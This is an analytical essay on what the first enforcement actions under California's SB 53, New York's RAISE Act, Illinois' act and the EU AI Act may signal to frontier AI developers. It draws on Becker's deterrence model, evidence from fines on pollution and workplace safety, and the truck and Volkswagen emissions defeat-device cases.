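# What the First Enforcement Actions Signal to Frontier AI Developers

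## What a company can learn from an enforcement action

An enforcement action is any formal step that an authority takes to make a company obey the law. It may be an information request (a demand for documents or answers, usually the start of an investigation), a lawsuit or a fine. Other companies under the same law also learn from the action, and when the law is new they have little else to learn from. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are now in that position. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The European Commission gained the power to fine AI developers in August 2026, and acts in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027.

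Suppose California's attorney general sues a frontier AI developer under SB 53. Lawyers at a rival company would need to update, which means revising their estimates of how likely their own company is to be sued, which of its practices might prompt a suit, and what a suit would cost. The company would then have to decide what to change. It might run more safety tests before its next release, or it might rewrite its safety framework, the published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models, to promise less. Both are understandable reactions to the lawsuit, but only the extra testing would make anyone safer.

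### When a violation pays

The usual starting point is a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker, "Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach". Becker treated the choice to break a law like any other choice under risk. For a company that cares only about expected profit, a violation pays when

G > p × F

where G is the gain from the violation, p the probability of punishment and F the penalty. If skipping a set of tests saves $200,000 and the penalty is $1 million, skipping them pays as long as the probability of punishment is below 20%.

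Becker's own version used utility rather than money so that it could cover offenders who fear or enjoy risk. The inequality above is the special case in which the offender is indifferent to risk. In that case p and F are perfect substitutes, since halving one and doubling the other leaves their product unchanged. Detection and trials are expensive, while a larger fine costs the state almost nothing, so Becker argued that a government can get the same deterrence more cheaply by punishing rarely and heavily. An attorney general can't follow that advice if the legislature has capped the fine. With F fixed at $1 million, even certain punishment would not deter a violation worth $1.5 million. That is a serious limit in laws that penalize only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

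The inequality is also too simple. The p that affects a company's decision is the decision-makers' estimate of the chance of enforcement, which can differ from the true frequency. An attorney general who is quietly preparing ten cases has so far deterred nobody. Announcing a single case may deter several companies, even if enforcement remains rare. Estimates can also differ within a company. The general counsel may revise an estimate on the day a case is filed, while the team that chooses which tests to run never hears about the filing.

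A public lawsuit can also damage a developer's reputation, and the developer may lose customers, staff and investors as a result. These losses begin when the authority files, well before any court rules. Let q be the probability of a public action and R the losses it brings. The violation is then profitable only if the gain G exceeds q × R plus the expected fine, p × F. Since q is at least as large as p, and no statute caps R, reputational losses may well deter violations more than fines do where fines are small. Nobody has a good figure for R, though, and it probably differs a lot between developers.

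Becker's offender also lacks a sense of duty, which many managers have. Some follow a safety law because they think it is right, and an action against a rival mostly reassures them that the rival cannot profit by cutting corners. A small fine can weaken that sense of duty. "A Fine Is a Price" (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes an experiment in which six Israeli day-care centers started fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness rose and stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. Parents seemed to have taken it as the price of a service. A low, capped penalty carries some of the same risk with AI companies, though they are very different from day-care parents.

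Economists and criminologists distinguish general deterrence, the effect of punishing one company on the conduct of others, from specific deterrence, the effect on the later conduct of the company punished. When a company's lawyers read about an enforcement action against a rival, any effect on their own company's conduct is general deterrence. They know less than the rival, which learns how much its defense cost and how much management time it took. The rival may also find the punishment bearable, which could leave it less deterred than before. General deterrence has the wider reach, because one case can affect every company under the law. There are few frontier developers, however, and each can reasonably wonder whether it is next.

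### Real changes and paper ones

A higher p gives a company a reason to change something, but the inequality doesn't specify what. The company can comply substantively, by changing its practices in ways that reduce the risk the law addresses, or symbolically, by adding documents, offices and procedures that look like obedience but leave the risk unchanged.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the idea in "Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures" (1992), using a survey of how 346 American organizations responded to civil rights law. The law forbade employment discrimination but was vague about what an employer had to do. Employers created equal-opportunity offices and written rules, which showed courts and the public that they were responding. Edelman did not claim that such structures are always empty, and an office created for show may hire people who take the job seriously.

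In many fields, American law reduces the liability of organizations that can show they have an "effective" internal compliance program. In "Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance" (2003), law professor Kimberly Krawiec found little evidence that these programs reduce misconduct. She argued that the result could be too little deterrence and a growing number of expensive programs that achieve little.

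In Becker's terms, symbolic compliance lowers p (the probability of a penalty) or F (its size) without lowering the risk of harm. If the enforcer cannot tell paperwork from safety work, a profit-minded company will choose whichever is cheaper, usually the paperwork, and more enforcement will produce more paperwork. The enforcer can prevent this only by examining things that paperwork cannot fix.

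This worry applies to SB 53 because many of its duties are duties to write something. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that the bill sets no particular standards for developers' disclosures. Developers must explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A thin framework could satisfy that requirement. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends the design, arguing that developers hold much of the technical expertise. The state trusts them to devise their own practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check the claims. The argument is reasonable, but the law's effectiveness then depends on those checks.

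Some provisions do push toward substance. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has both rules and requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in its framework, where the California bill only required a description of how the developer "approaches" it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit from 2028. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must examine whether the developer has named senior people to carry out the rules and given them real authority.

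Krawiec's worry remains even in Illinois. The auditor there checks compliance with the act's rules on frameworks and reports, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework could presumably get a clean report. There will be no required audits under SB 53 for comparison, because its drafters dropped an audit requirement that would have started in 2030.

### How far one case moves an estimate

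How much the lawyers should change their estimate of p after reading about the suit depends on how much they knew before. A small calculation shows the size of the change.

A Beta distribution is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Its two parameters behave like counts. Here, a is the number of public allegations that led to an enforcement action, and b is the number that did not. The expected probability of enforcement is a/(a + b). Each new allegation adds one to a if the authority acts and one to b if it does not.

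Suppose the law is new and the lawyers start from Beta(1,19), as if they had seen twenty allegations, one of which led to an action. Their estimate is then 1/20, or 5%. If the attorney general sues the rival, the distribution becomes Beta(2,19) and the estimate nearly doubles to 2/21, about 9.5%.

A company under an old law with a long record might start from Beta(6,114). Its estimate is also 5%, but it is based on 120 allegations. The same single action raises it to 7/121, about 5.8%, and the company would have to see six actions in a row to reach 9.5%. A first case has a larger effect because companies are still unsure of their estimates when it happens.

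Inaction also changes the estimates. If ten public allegations pass with no action, the new-law estimate falls from 5% to 1/30, about 3.3%. Starting from 5%, one action moves the estimate nineteen times as far as one non-action, but non-actions are common and their effect adds up. If the attorney general sues after those ten allegations, the estimate rises only to 2/31, about 6.5%, compared with 9.5% after a prompt suit. An authority that waits for the perfect first case therefore loses some of the effect that suing would have had on the estimate.

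The change looks modest in dollar terms. For a $1 million penalty, an increase in the probability of being fined from 5% to 9.5% raises the expected fine from $50,000 to about $95,000. A violation worth $70,000 to the company would no longer be profitable, but one worth $200,000 still would be, unless damage to the company's reputation made up the difference.

The 5% figure is invented, and a careful lawyer would question the example's assumptions. It gives every allegation the same fixed probability, independent of the others. In practice, a small enforcement office that has taken on one big case may have no staff left for another. But a first win can make the next suit easier to bring, and an election can change the probability suddenly. The example also assumes that the allegation against the rival resembles whatever someone might allege against the lawyers' own company.

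It also assumes that the lawyers can see the cases in which regulators took no action. They can count newspaper stories, but all three state acts exempt the incident reports that developers send to the government from public-records requests. The agencies must publish yearly summaries, but these give only anonymized totals. Outsiders will therefore see the lawsuits but learn little about the reports that didn't lead to one. An agency that is silent after an allegation may also still be investigating.

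Finally, the probability in the example is the chance that a public allegation leads to some action, which may be only an information request, whereas p in Becker's inequality is the chance that a violation leads to a penalty. To estimate p, a company has to multiply the example's probability by the chance that the violation comes to light and by the chance that an action ends in a penalty. If each of those is one half, 9.5% shrinks to about 2.4%. A developer that is confident its lapses will stay hidden therefore has less reason to worry about a rival's trial.

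### What the first case reveals

The calculation captures only the news that the authority is willing to act, which matters when a law is new. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state opened registration for large developers in November 2026, but a spokesperson declined to say what action it might take against companies that fail to register. Until a company fails to register and the state responds, developers can only guess whether it will send a reminder or go to court.

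The filing also shows what conduct the authority cares about. SB 53's penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026), covers a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. A first suit over a missing document would prompt other companies to check their deadlines. A suit over a false statement would prompt them to have lawyers edit their press releases, and perhaps to publish less. A company that wants to avoid a suit over an unreported incident needs people who notice incidents. In effect, each kind of conduct has its own p, and a case about one need not change the others much.

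A company learns later, sometimes years later, whether the legal theory survives. The false-statement rule has an exception for statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, and judges will decide how wide that exception is. The state acts' penalty sections also don't explain how to count violations. If a developer's framework commits it to running a test on five models and it skips the test on all of them, that could be one violation or five, and the maximum penalty under SB 53 would be $1 million or $5 million. A settlement leaves such questions open, while a dismissal answers them in the companies' favor and could push their estimate of p below its level before the suit.

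The remedy is the last part of an enforcement action to become public. If the case ends with a promise to write a better policy, other developers will conclude that the authority wants better policies, and they will write them. If it ends with outside testers inside the company, they may arrange their own testing before an authority requires it. They learn little from a fine alone except its size. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. A few weeks out of the European market might cost a developer more than many fines would.

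### The laws and their maximum penalties

The three state acts share most of their structure. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and their main civil penalties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The maximum penalties are also low in all three acts, because legislators reduced them.

SB 53's forerunner, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing behind a model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An earlier version of SB 53 itself set a maximum of $10 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the reduction to $1 million among the changes that answered the bill's opponents. New York then amended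 its RAISE Act to cut its maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. The limit for a first violation had been $10 million and is now $1 million, while the limit for later ones dropped from $30 million to $3 million.

By the deterrence inequality, if the penalty F falls tenfold, the probability of enforcement p must rise tenfold to compensate. A 5% chance of losing $10 million has the same expected cost as a 50% chance of losing $1 million, and no new enforcement office is likely to act on half of all violations. New York and Illinois at least triple the ceiling for repeat violations, which adds some specific deterrence that California's flat cap lacks. Developers might also owe more than the caps, because the New York and Illinois acts preserve duties and remedies under other laws, which an attorney general may be able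 to invoke in additional claims.

Under *Article 101* of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to providers with turnover above €500 million. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a provider for breaking the act's rules, ignoring an information request or answering one misleadingly. Appealing is a risk because the Court of Justice may raise a fine as well as reduce or cancel it.

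The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the article on fines took effect a year later, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. Illinois also staggers its duties. New York's statute places the administering office inside the Department of Financial Services, whereas Chip Dispatch names a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust. The office can charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration statement, but only the attorney general can sue for the larger sums.

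| Law | Start date | Who enforces | Maximum penalty | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 1, 2026 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Counsel Stack |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 1, 2027 | Attorney General; administering office for registration | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day over registration | New York State Senate |
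| SB 315 (Illinois) | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Illinois General Assembly |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

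## Fines on American factories and the conduct of other factories

The new AI laws have produced too few cases for anyone to measure their deterrent effect. American pollution and workplace safety laws have produced thousands, and economists studying them have found that penalizing one factory changes what other factories do, often by a lot. The reasons are less clear, but they matter for predicting how AI developers will react.

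### The effect of one fine

*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) covers 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills between 1988 and 1996. Each mill's permit limited how much suspended solids and organic matter, which uses up a river's oxygen as it decays, it could discharge in its wastewater. The mills measured their own discharges and reported them every month, so the data include violations that occurred when no inspector had visited. These self-reports seem credible because deliberate misreporting could send an employee to jail, and mills did not report significantly more violations when an inspector was present.

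Regulators rarely fined the mills, which committed 423 violations and received 24 fines. The fines averaged $48,000, and the smallest was $500. Regulators also issued 44 formal nonmonetary sanctions, such as administrative orders and notices of noncompliance.

The study used a statistical model to estimate the probability that a given pipe would exceed its limit for a given pollutant in a given month. The model accounted for the mill's size, its past emissions, the season, the state and many other factors. Two of the variables concerned recent fines: whether the authority had fined any mill in the state in the past 12 months, and whether it had fined this particular mill. The first variable also covers the fined mill, so the second measures only that mill's additional response. For each actual fine, the study then compared the violations that the model predicted with and without it.

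On average, a fine reduced the probability of a violation across the state by about 64% in the following year, with reductions ranging from 31% to 75% between states. Including the fined mill's additional response raised the average only to 67%, and that addition was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so other mills responded about as strongly as the fined one. In the second year the reduction was about 27%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect on either the sanctioned mills or the others.

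In absolute terms the gain was small. The average jurisdiction had about two violations a year, so a 64% cut prevents one or so.

One objection is that regulators may impose fines after a bad spell, when violations would have fallen anyway. Shimshack and Ward partly answer this by noting that more than five months passed on average between a violation and the fine, while a mill's bad spells lasted three months at most. It is harder to rule out that a state's regulator became tougher in several ways at once, perhaps after an election, and that the mills were responding to all of them. The result also rests on only 24 fines, from eight authorities.

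### Why such small fines might work

Money alone can hardly explain the result. Mills received 24 fines for 423 violations, so a mill that broke its limit faced roughly a 6% chance of a fine, or an expected cost of about $2,700. Doubling that expected cost would add $2,700, which is trivial for a paper mill.

One possible explanation is that many violations were cheap to avoid. Shimshack and Ward attribute them mostly to choices about production, maintenance and staff attention, and consider true accidents unusual. A manager who has the treatment equipment serviced a month early may prevent a violation at little cost. A fine can also bring bad publicity or sour a mill's relations with its regulator, and the $48,000 figure doesn't include that harm.

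The size of the fine seems to have mattered much less than its existence. A 1% larger fine lowered the probability of a violation by about 0.11%, so doubling a fine would reduce violations by only about 7%. The estimate is based on the logarithm of the fine, which builds in some of the diminishing effect of larger fines. The small effect of size is mildly encouraging for the AI laws with $1 million caps, at least where compliance is cheap.

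The result is also surprising because the Clean Water Act dates from 1972, and in the Beta calculation one new case barely moves an estimate based on a long record. But even under this old law, managers had very few fines to learn from. Most of the 23 authorities in the study never fined a mill for these pollutants in nine years, and the eight that did averaged three fines each. Shimshack and Ward add that plants give more weight to recent events when they think the regulator may be changing, so a fine's influence fades over time. If AI developers reason the same way, much of the effect of a first suit under SB 53 could be gone within two years unless the attorney general brings another.

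### Why the effect stops at the state line

In their model of the mills, Shimshack and Ward assumed that a fine can affect only mills under the same authority. They did not test for an effect in neighboring states.

The assumption is reasonable. If Wisconsin's environmental agency fines a mill, other Wisconsin mills learn that the agency regulating them is willing to fine. A mill in Minnesota learns about an agency that has no power over it. The fine changes what the study calls the regulator's reputation, meaning companies' beliefs about how readily a particular authority punishes. Some mills in the study answered to regional offices of the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which cover several states. The study treated each of those states separately too, because news might not travel freely between them. If mills across the border did react, the study would tend to understate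 the total effect of a fine.

Unlike a mill, which stands in one state, a large frontier developer may answer to three states and the European Commission. A California fine would therefore be relevant to every developer under SB 53, wherever its headquarters are. It would be much weaker evidence of New York's willingness to sue, although a California court's reading of similar wording might help a New York case.

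### Threat or reminder

Shimshack and Ward had to infer what managers believed from what their mills did. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, asked managers directly. They chose eight prominent "signal cases" that the EPA had announced in the second half of 2000. In one, corroded pipes at a Kentucky chemical plant released a cloud of sulfuric acid, and 1,000 residents had to leave their homes. In another, a vice president of a Denver electroplating company received a 12-month sentence after ignoring 56 warnings over ten years. The researchers then telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 facilities in the same industries and areas.

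Only 42% of respondents recognized the signal case from their own industry when the interviewer described it. But 89% could recall at least one fine against another company, and 63% said that news of a penalty elsewhere had led their own facility to act. The most common action was reviewing existing programs (57%), and 32% had installed new equipment.

The 63% figure covers many years and many cases, because the interviewers asked whether a penalty at another company had *ever* prompted action. For the signal cases alone, Thornton and colleagues estimate, using several assumptions, that 10% to 20% of facilities responded. Both figures depend on managers' own accounts of what they did.

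The managers did not behave much like Becker's calculating offender. Of those willing to guess the fine in the signal case, 68% guessed about a tenth of the actual amount. Managers who thought detection and a fine more likely were no more likely to have acted, and recognizing the signal case made no significant difference either. Managers who could describe particular cases from memory reported more action, but knowing the cases may not have caused it, since a conscientious manager probably both reads about enforcement and maintains the equipment.

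Thornton and colleagues concluded that penalties mostly work in two other ways. Neither requires a company to change its estimate of its own risk. News of a case reminds a company that already means to comply to check whether it does, and sometimes the check turns up a problem. The news also reassures the company that competitors who cheat get caught, so its own spending on compliance doesn't look foolish. When the interviewers revealed the penalty in the signal case, 85% of managers called it reasonable, and most of those who objected thought it too lenient.

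Reminders could explain much of what happened at the mills too. If violations came from neglected maintenance, a fine at a mill down the river might prompt a manager to check the pumps, and the manager's attention would fade after a year or so. Comparing mills across state lines could help separate the explanations, because a story in the trade press can remind a manager in any state, while an agency's reputation should matter only where the agency has power. Neither study made that comparison. The failure of orders and notices counts somewhat against the reminder explanation, since an order should be as effective a reminder as a $500 fine, though the other mills may never have heard about the orders.

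The survey is a weaker guide to new laws. By 2000 the United States had been enforcing its environmental laws seriously for more than 25 years, and many companies took enforcement for granted. Thornton and colleagues acknowledge that their research reveals little about the early stages of a regulatory program, when news of individual cases may matter more. In *Motivating Management*, which drew on interviews in the chemical and electroplating industries, Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004) similarly found that in established programs the overall effect of sustained inspection and enforcement was far more important than that of single cases. AI developers have not yet faced sustained enforcement, so deterrence depends more on each case.

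### Publicity without a larger fine

When a regulator fines a company, rivals learn about both the fine and the embarrassment. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied the embarrassment separately using a rule at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It did not announce the threshold. A company with a $39,000 penalty had probably behaved much like one with a $41,000 penalty, but was less likely to appear in the newspaper. Johnson compared what happened afterwards at workplaces near companies just below the threshold and at workplaces near those just above it.

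The offices followed the rule loosely. In Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming*, crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Later inspections of workplaces in the same sector and within 5 kilometers of the penalized one found 0.45 fewer violations on average if the penalty had been above the threshold. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives the effect of an actual press release, about 1.7 fewer violations. That is a 73% reduction from the average of about 2.4 violations at workplaces near a company just below the threshold.

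Several checks support the finding. Johnson tried false thresholds at other dollar amounts and found no effect. Nearby workplaces in other sectors did not improve. The result was also much the same for inspections OSHA had planned in advance, which matters because inspections that follow accidents or complaints might involve different kinds of workplaces.

OSHA's ordinary tool is the inspection, which earlier research found reduces later violations at the same workplace by 28% to 48%. A press release about one company therefore improved its close neighbors more than inspecting each of them would have. In the published article, Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match a single press release. The draft's figure was at least 40, but it counted only workplaces within 5 kilometers. Johnson (2022), in slides on *Regulation by Shaming*, reports that workplaces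 up to 50 kilometers away improved about 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each one. The figure of 210 thus depends heavily on how many similar workplaces are nearby, and it doesn't carry over to an industry with six companies.

Press releases also seem to have prevented injuries. In the 2017 draft, inspections prompted by a death or the hospitalization of several workers were 47% less common among nearby workplaces in the three years after a press release. Such accidents are rare, so the estimate is rough, but it is good evidence of substantive compliance because a company can't easily avoid a fatal accident with paperwork.

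Johnson doubts that OSHA's reputation explains the improvement. In a small sample, the publicized companies improved too, although they had already paid a penalty and had little left to learn about OSHA's willingness to impose one. Other workplaces also didn't focus on the violations described in the press release, as they might have if they thought OSHA was cracking down on those. The most informative result is that a press release led to 3.9 fewer violations at nearby workplaces where unions were strong, but had no detectable effect where unions were weak. Johnson infers that employers wanted to avoid giving their workers an argument for higher pay or better conditions. Places with strong unions differ from others in many ways, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

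Other business relationships may also matter. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, Starbucks dropped a flavoring manufacturer a week after an OSHA press release described its safety violations. A former head of OSHA told Johnson that company lawyers had said their clients feared a press release more than a fine. This remark is thirdhand, but it is consistent with the numbers.

In terms of the deterrence model, Shimshack and Ward emphasize the probability of a fine, and Johnson emphasizes the losses from publicity. These explanations are compatible. Mill managers may well have read about their neighbors' fines in the newspaper, and the mill data can't separate the effect of a fine from the effect of its coverage. The companies on both sides of Johnson's threshold had all received penalties that were large by OSHA's standards, so the study measures what publicity adds to a penalty.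 An attorney general who only issued press releases might see a smaller effect.

### How general the results are

Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, reviewed the wider research on pollution and concluded that enforcement consistently deters both the plant that regulators target and other plants, reducing emissions as well as recorded violations. The emissions finding matters because a plant could in principle reduce its violations by managing its paperwork or its permit, without polluting less. The review is not fully independent of the mill study, since Shimshack worked on both.

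Companies do not all respond to enforcement in the same way. *When and why do plants comply?* (2005) covers air pollution at 116 pulp and paper mills from 1979 to 1990. Mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections than other mills did, but more to other enforcement actions. Frontier developers are large firms, so there is some reason to expect inspections to affect them less than other enforcement actions would. In the interviews in *Motivating Management*, however, deterrence in general mattered less to large companies than to small ones.

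The evidence on whether the size of a fine matters is also mixed. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* describes an experiment in which environmental managers chose between hypothetical scenarios. They were equally sensitive to the size of a fine and to its likelihood, as Becker's model predicts for a company indifferent to risk. At the paper mills, size had mattered little. The results may differ because the scenarios presumably stated the size and likelihood clearly, while the managers in the telephone survey knew neither very well.

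The EPA fines repeat violators of air pollution rules more heavily and may designate them "high priority violators", which brings closer scrutiny. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimated the effect of this escalation using data on 107,705 plants, according to a summary by Figueiredo. It modeled when each plant would invest in pollution control, then simulated a regulator that ignored plants' histories. With the same total fines, pollution damage would be 164% higher. Keeping the damage constant would require 519% more in fines.

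A made-up example shows why escalation saves so much. At its first violation, a plant discovers a fault that will cause two more unless it spends $100,000 on repairs. A flat fine must exceed $50,000 per violation to make the repair worthwhile, and a plant that has had a single unlucky accident pays the same fine. If the regulator instead charges $5,000 for a first violation and $60,000 for each later one, the plant with the fault still makes the repair, because two more violations would cost it $120,000. Both plants then pay only $5,000 in fines.

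These results come from simulations that depend on how well the model describes plants' decisions, and they mainly concern specific deterrence. Still, they support the higher caps for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. A small first fine is less disappointing if it exposes the company to larger fines for later violations.

### What carries over to AI developers

A researcher who repeated the mill study with AI developers would have far less data, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. Shimshack and Ward had 32,953 monthly observations, and Johnson's main comparison used more than 21,000 inspections. If three AI developers did more safety testing in the year after a lawsuit, nobody could be sure the lawsuit was the reason, since they would also have released new models, hired new people and perhaps had safety scares of their own.

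News of an enforcement action spreads more easily among frontier developers because there are so few of them. More than half of the managers in the telephone survey had not heard of the signal case in their own industry, but a frontier developer's general counsel is very unlikely to miss the first suit under SB 53. Staff may also react. Most AI researchers are not in unions, but many could easily find a job at a rival, which gives them some of the leverage that Johnson's results point to. But these companies are in the news every day, so one more bad story may hurt them less than an OSHA press release would hurt a poultry plant that gets no other coverage that year.

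The cost of compliance is a bigger difference. If the mills' violations were cheap to avoid, their response to a $48,000 fine suggests how companies behave when compliance is cheap. A lawsuit might well persuade developers to file incident reports on time or to run a test they had promised and forgotten. The factory evidence gives much less reason to think a lawsuit would persuade a developer to delay a model worth billions of dollars.

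Factories also face routine inspections, which SB 53 does not include. The EPA carried out 19,000 inspections in fiscal year 2011, according to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement*, and the mills in Shimshack and Ward's study were each inspected about once a year. The mills also filed monthly reports that revealed most violations to regulators, so their main uncertainty was whether a fine would follow, whereas an AI developer can hope that nobody discovers the violation.

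Finally, the regulator and the mill agreed on what to measure. A permit stated how much solid matter a pipe could discharge, and a laboratory could weigh it. There is no accepted unit for the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon or acts outside its developer's control. Researchers dispute what the existing tests show, and under SB 53 developers write the frameworks the state will judge them against. A drop in reported incidents after a lawsuit could mean that developers had become safer or that they had become more reluctant to classify events as incidents. Even with an agreed measurement, a company can falsify its test results, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

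## Engines built to pass emissions tests

A defeat device is a part of a vehicle's design, usually software, that weakens the pollution controls in ordinary driving but not during the official test. The laboratory's readings are accurate for the test but don't reflect emissions in ordinary driving. In 1998, American authorities settled with seven makers of heavy diesel engines over such devices. In 2015, they caught Volkswagen doing much the same in cars, even though the first case had been widely known for 17 years.

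### Truck engines in 1998

The official test for truck engines simulated stop-and-go city driving. At highway speeds the engines' computers switched to a fuel-saving mode that produced more nitrogen oxides (NOx), according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking. The software could do this without recognizing the test, because the test left out steady highway driving. The EPA counted 1.3 million such engines, which emitted up to three times the normal level of NOx.

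The EPA found the problem partly by accident, as He and Jin (2017) recount in *A Historical Review of the U.S. Vehicle Emission Compliance Program*. One of its engineers, Leo Breton, had invented a device for measuring emissions on the road. While collecting data for a new regulation, EPA staff fitted it to a couple of trucks, drove them around Virginia and noticed that the pollution controls were behaving oddly. An engine maker also anonymously tipped off the agency about its competitors. The road measurements were too rough to use in court, so the EPA had the companies bring in engines and ran them on the official test cycle and then on slightly altered cycles, which produced very different results.

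The seven companies held about 95% of the American market. They paid $83.4 million in civil penalties and agreed to recall or retrofit engines and to test them in use. They also had to meet the 2004 emission standards 15 months early, which cost them more than the fines. The total cost was over $1 billion, according to He and Jin.

The companies admitted nothing, and there was no trial. Caterpillar said that its engines had never used any device to evade the rules, as DieselNet reported. Many in the industry thought that an engine only had to meet the limit on the test cycle, and a Heavy Duty Trucking columnist heard secondhand that one manufacturer had a letter in which the EPA said so. The companies settled anyway because the EPA could refuse to certify their new engines, which could not be sold without certification. A congressional committee called the EPA "grossly negligent" for keeping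 a test that it had reason to think inadequate, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *House Report Blasts EPA Over Truck Emissions* (2000).

### Volkswagen's cars

In the EPA's basic test for cars, a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds for 1,874 seconds while the wheels turn on rollers. Volkswagen's software checked whether the car's behavior matched the test. If it did, the pollution controls worked fully. Otherwise the engine recirculated less exhaust gas and, in some models, injected less of the urea that breaks down NOx. Emissions on the road were 10 to 40 times the limit. After a 2014 update, the software also checked the angle of the steering wheel, according to an indictment described in The Truth About Cars' *Indictment* (2016). The angle is a useful clue because a car on rollers can travel for miles without turning. Volkswagen told customers that the update was a repair.

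Outsiders discovered the cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group that also published He and Jin's history, commissioned West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on American roads. A BMW stayed within the limits, but two Volkswagens far exceeded them. After the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen recalled about 500,000 cars for a software fix that didn't work, and gave regulators a series of technical explanations. It admitted using the device in September 2015, after the EPA and California's air regulator said they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a better explanation.

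A $14.7 billion settlement followed in 2016, including about $10 billion to buy back cars. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by false statements. It paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, and accepted an independent monitor for up to three years. The Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* calculates a range of $17.1 billion to $34.2 billion for the criminal fine under federal sentencing guidelines. Prosecutors took about 20% off the bottom of that range for cooperation, then credited $11 billion that Volkswagen had already agreed to pay to customers and into a fund to offset the pollution. Volkswagen received the cooperation discount even though it had not reported itself and some of its employees had destroyed documents.

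### Why the first case did not prevent the second

Earlier penalties were tiny compared with what Volkswagen paid. The table's figures come from He and Jin, except for the counts of truck engines and Volkswagen cars, which come from the EPA. The Toyota case concerned undisclosed limits of a system for detecting fuel vapor leaks, not a defeat device.

| Case | Vehicles or engines | Penalty | Penalty per vehicle or engine | Total cost to the companies |
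|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors, 1995 | 470,000 | $11 million | $23 | $45 million |
| Seven engine makers, 1998 | 1.3 million | $83.4 million | $64 | over $1 billion |
| Toyota, 2003 | 2.2 million | $500,000 | $0.23 | $34 million |
| Volkswagen, 2016–2017 | 590,000 | $4.3 billion | about $7,300 | over $23 billion (including Canada) |

The law had allowed penalties of $25,000 per engine from the start, but the engine makers paid about a quarter of 1% of that. Even in 2014, the record civil penalty under the Clean Air Act was the $100 million that Hyundai and Kia paid, according to the Justice Department. Fortune (2018) reported that when investors later sued Volkswagen, the company argued that lawyers had told its managers the risk of fines was manageable. This is a defendant's account, and it concerns 2015 rather than the earlier decision to install the software, but a lawyer who looked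 up past cases could easily have given that advice.

Small penalties are probably not the whole explanation, because the practice seems to have continued after Volkswagen's enormous one. The Japanese truck maker Hino submitted false or misleading emissions data for over a decade, for engines up to model year 2019, according to the EPA's *Hino Motors Clean Air Act Settlement Summary*. Some of those submissions probably came after Volkswagen's guilty plea. Cummins, one of the seven companies from the 1998 case, agreed to pay $1.675 billion over alleged defeat devices in Ram pickup trucks but admitted no wrongdoing, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Cummins Agrees to Pay Record-Setting Emissions Penalty* (2023). If the allegations are true, the penalty Cummins paid in the first case did not deter it permanently.

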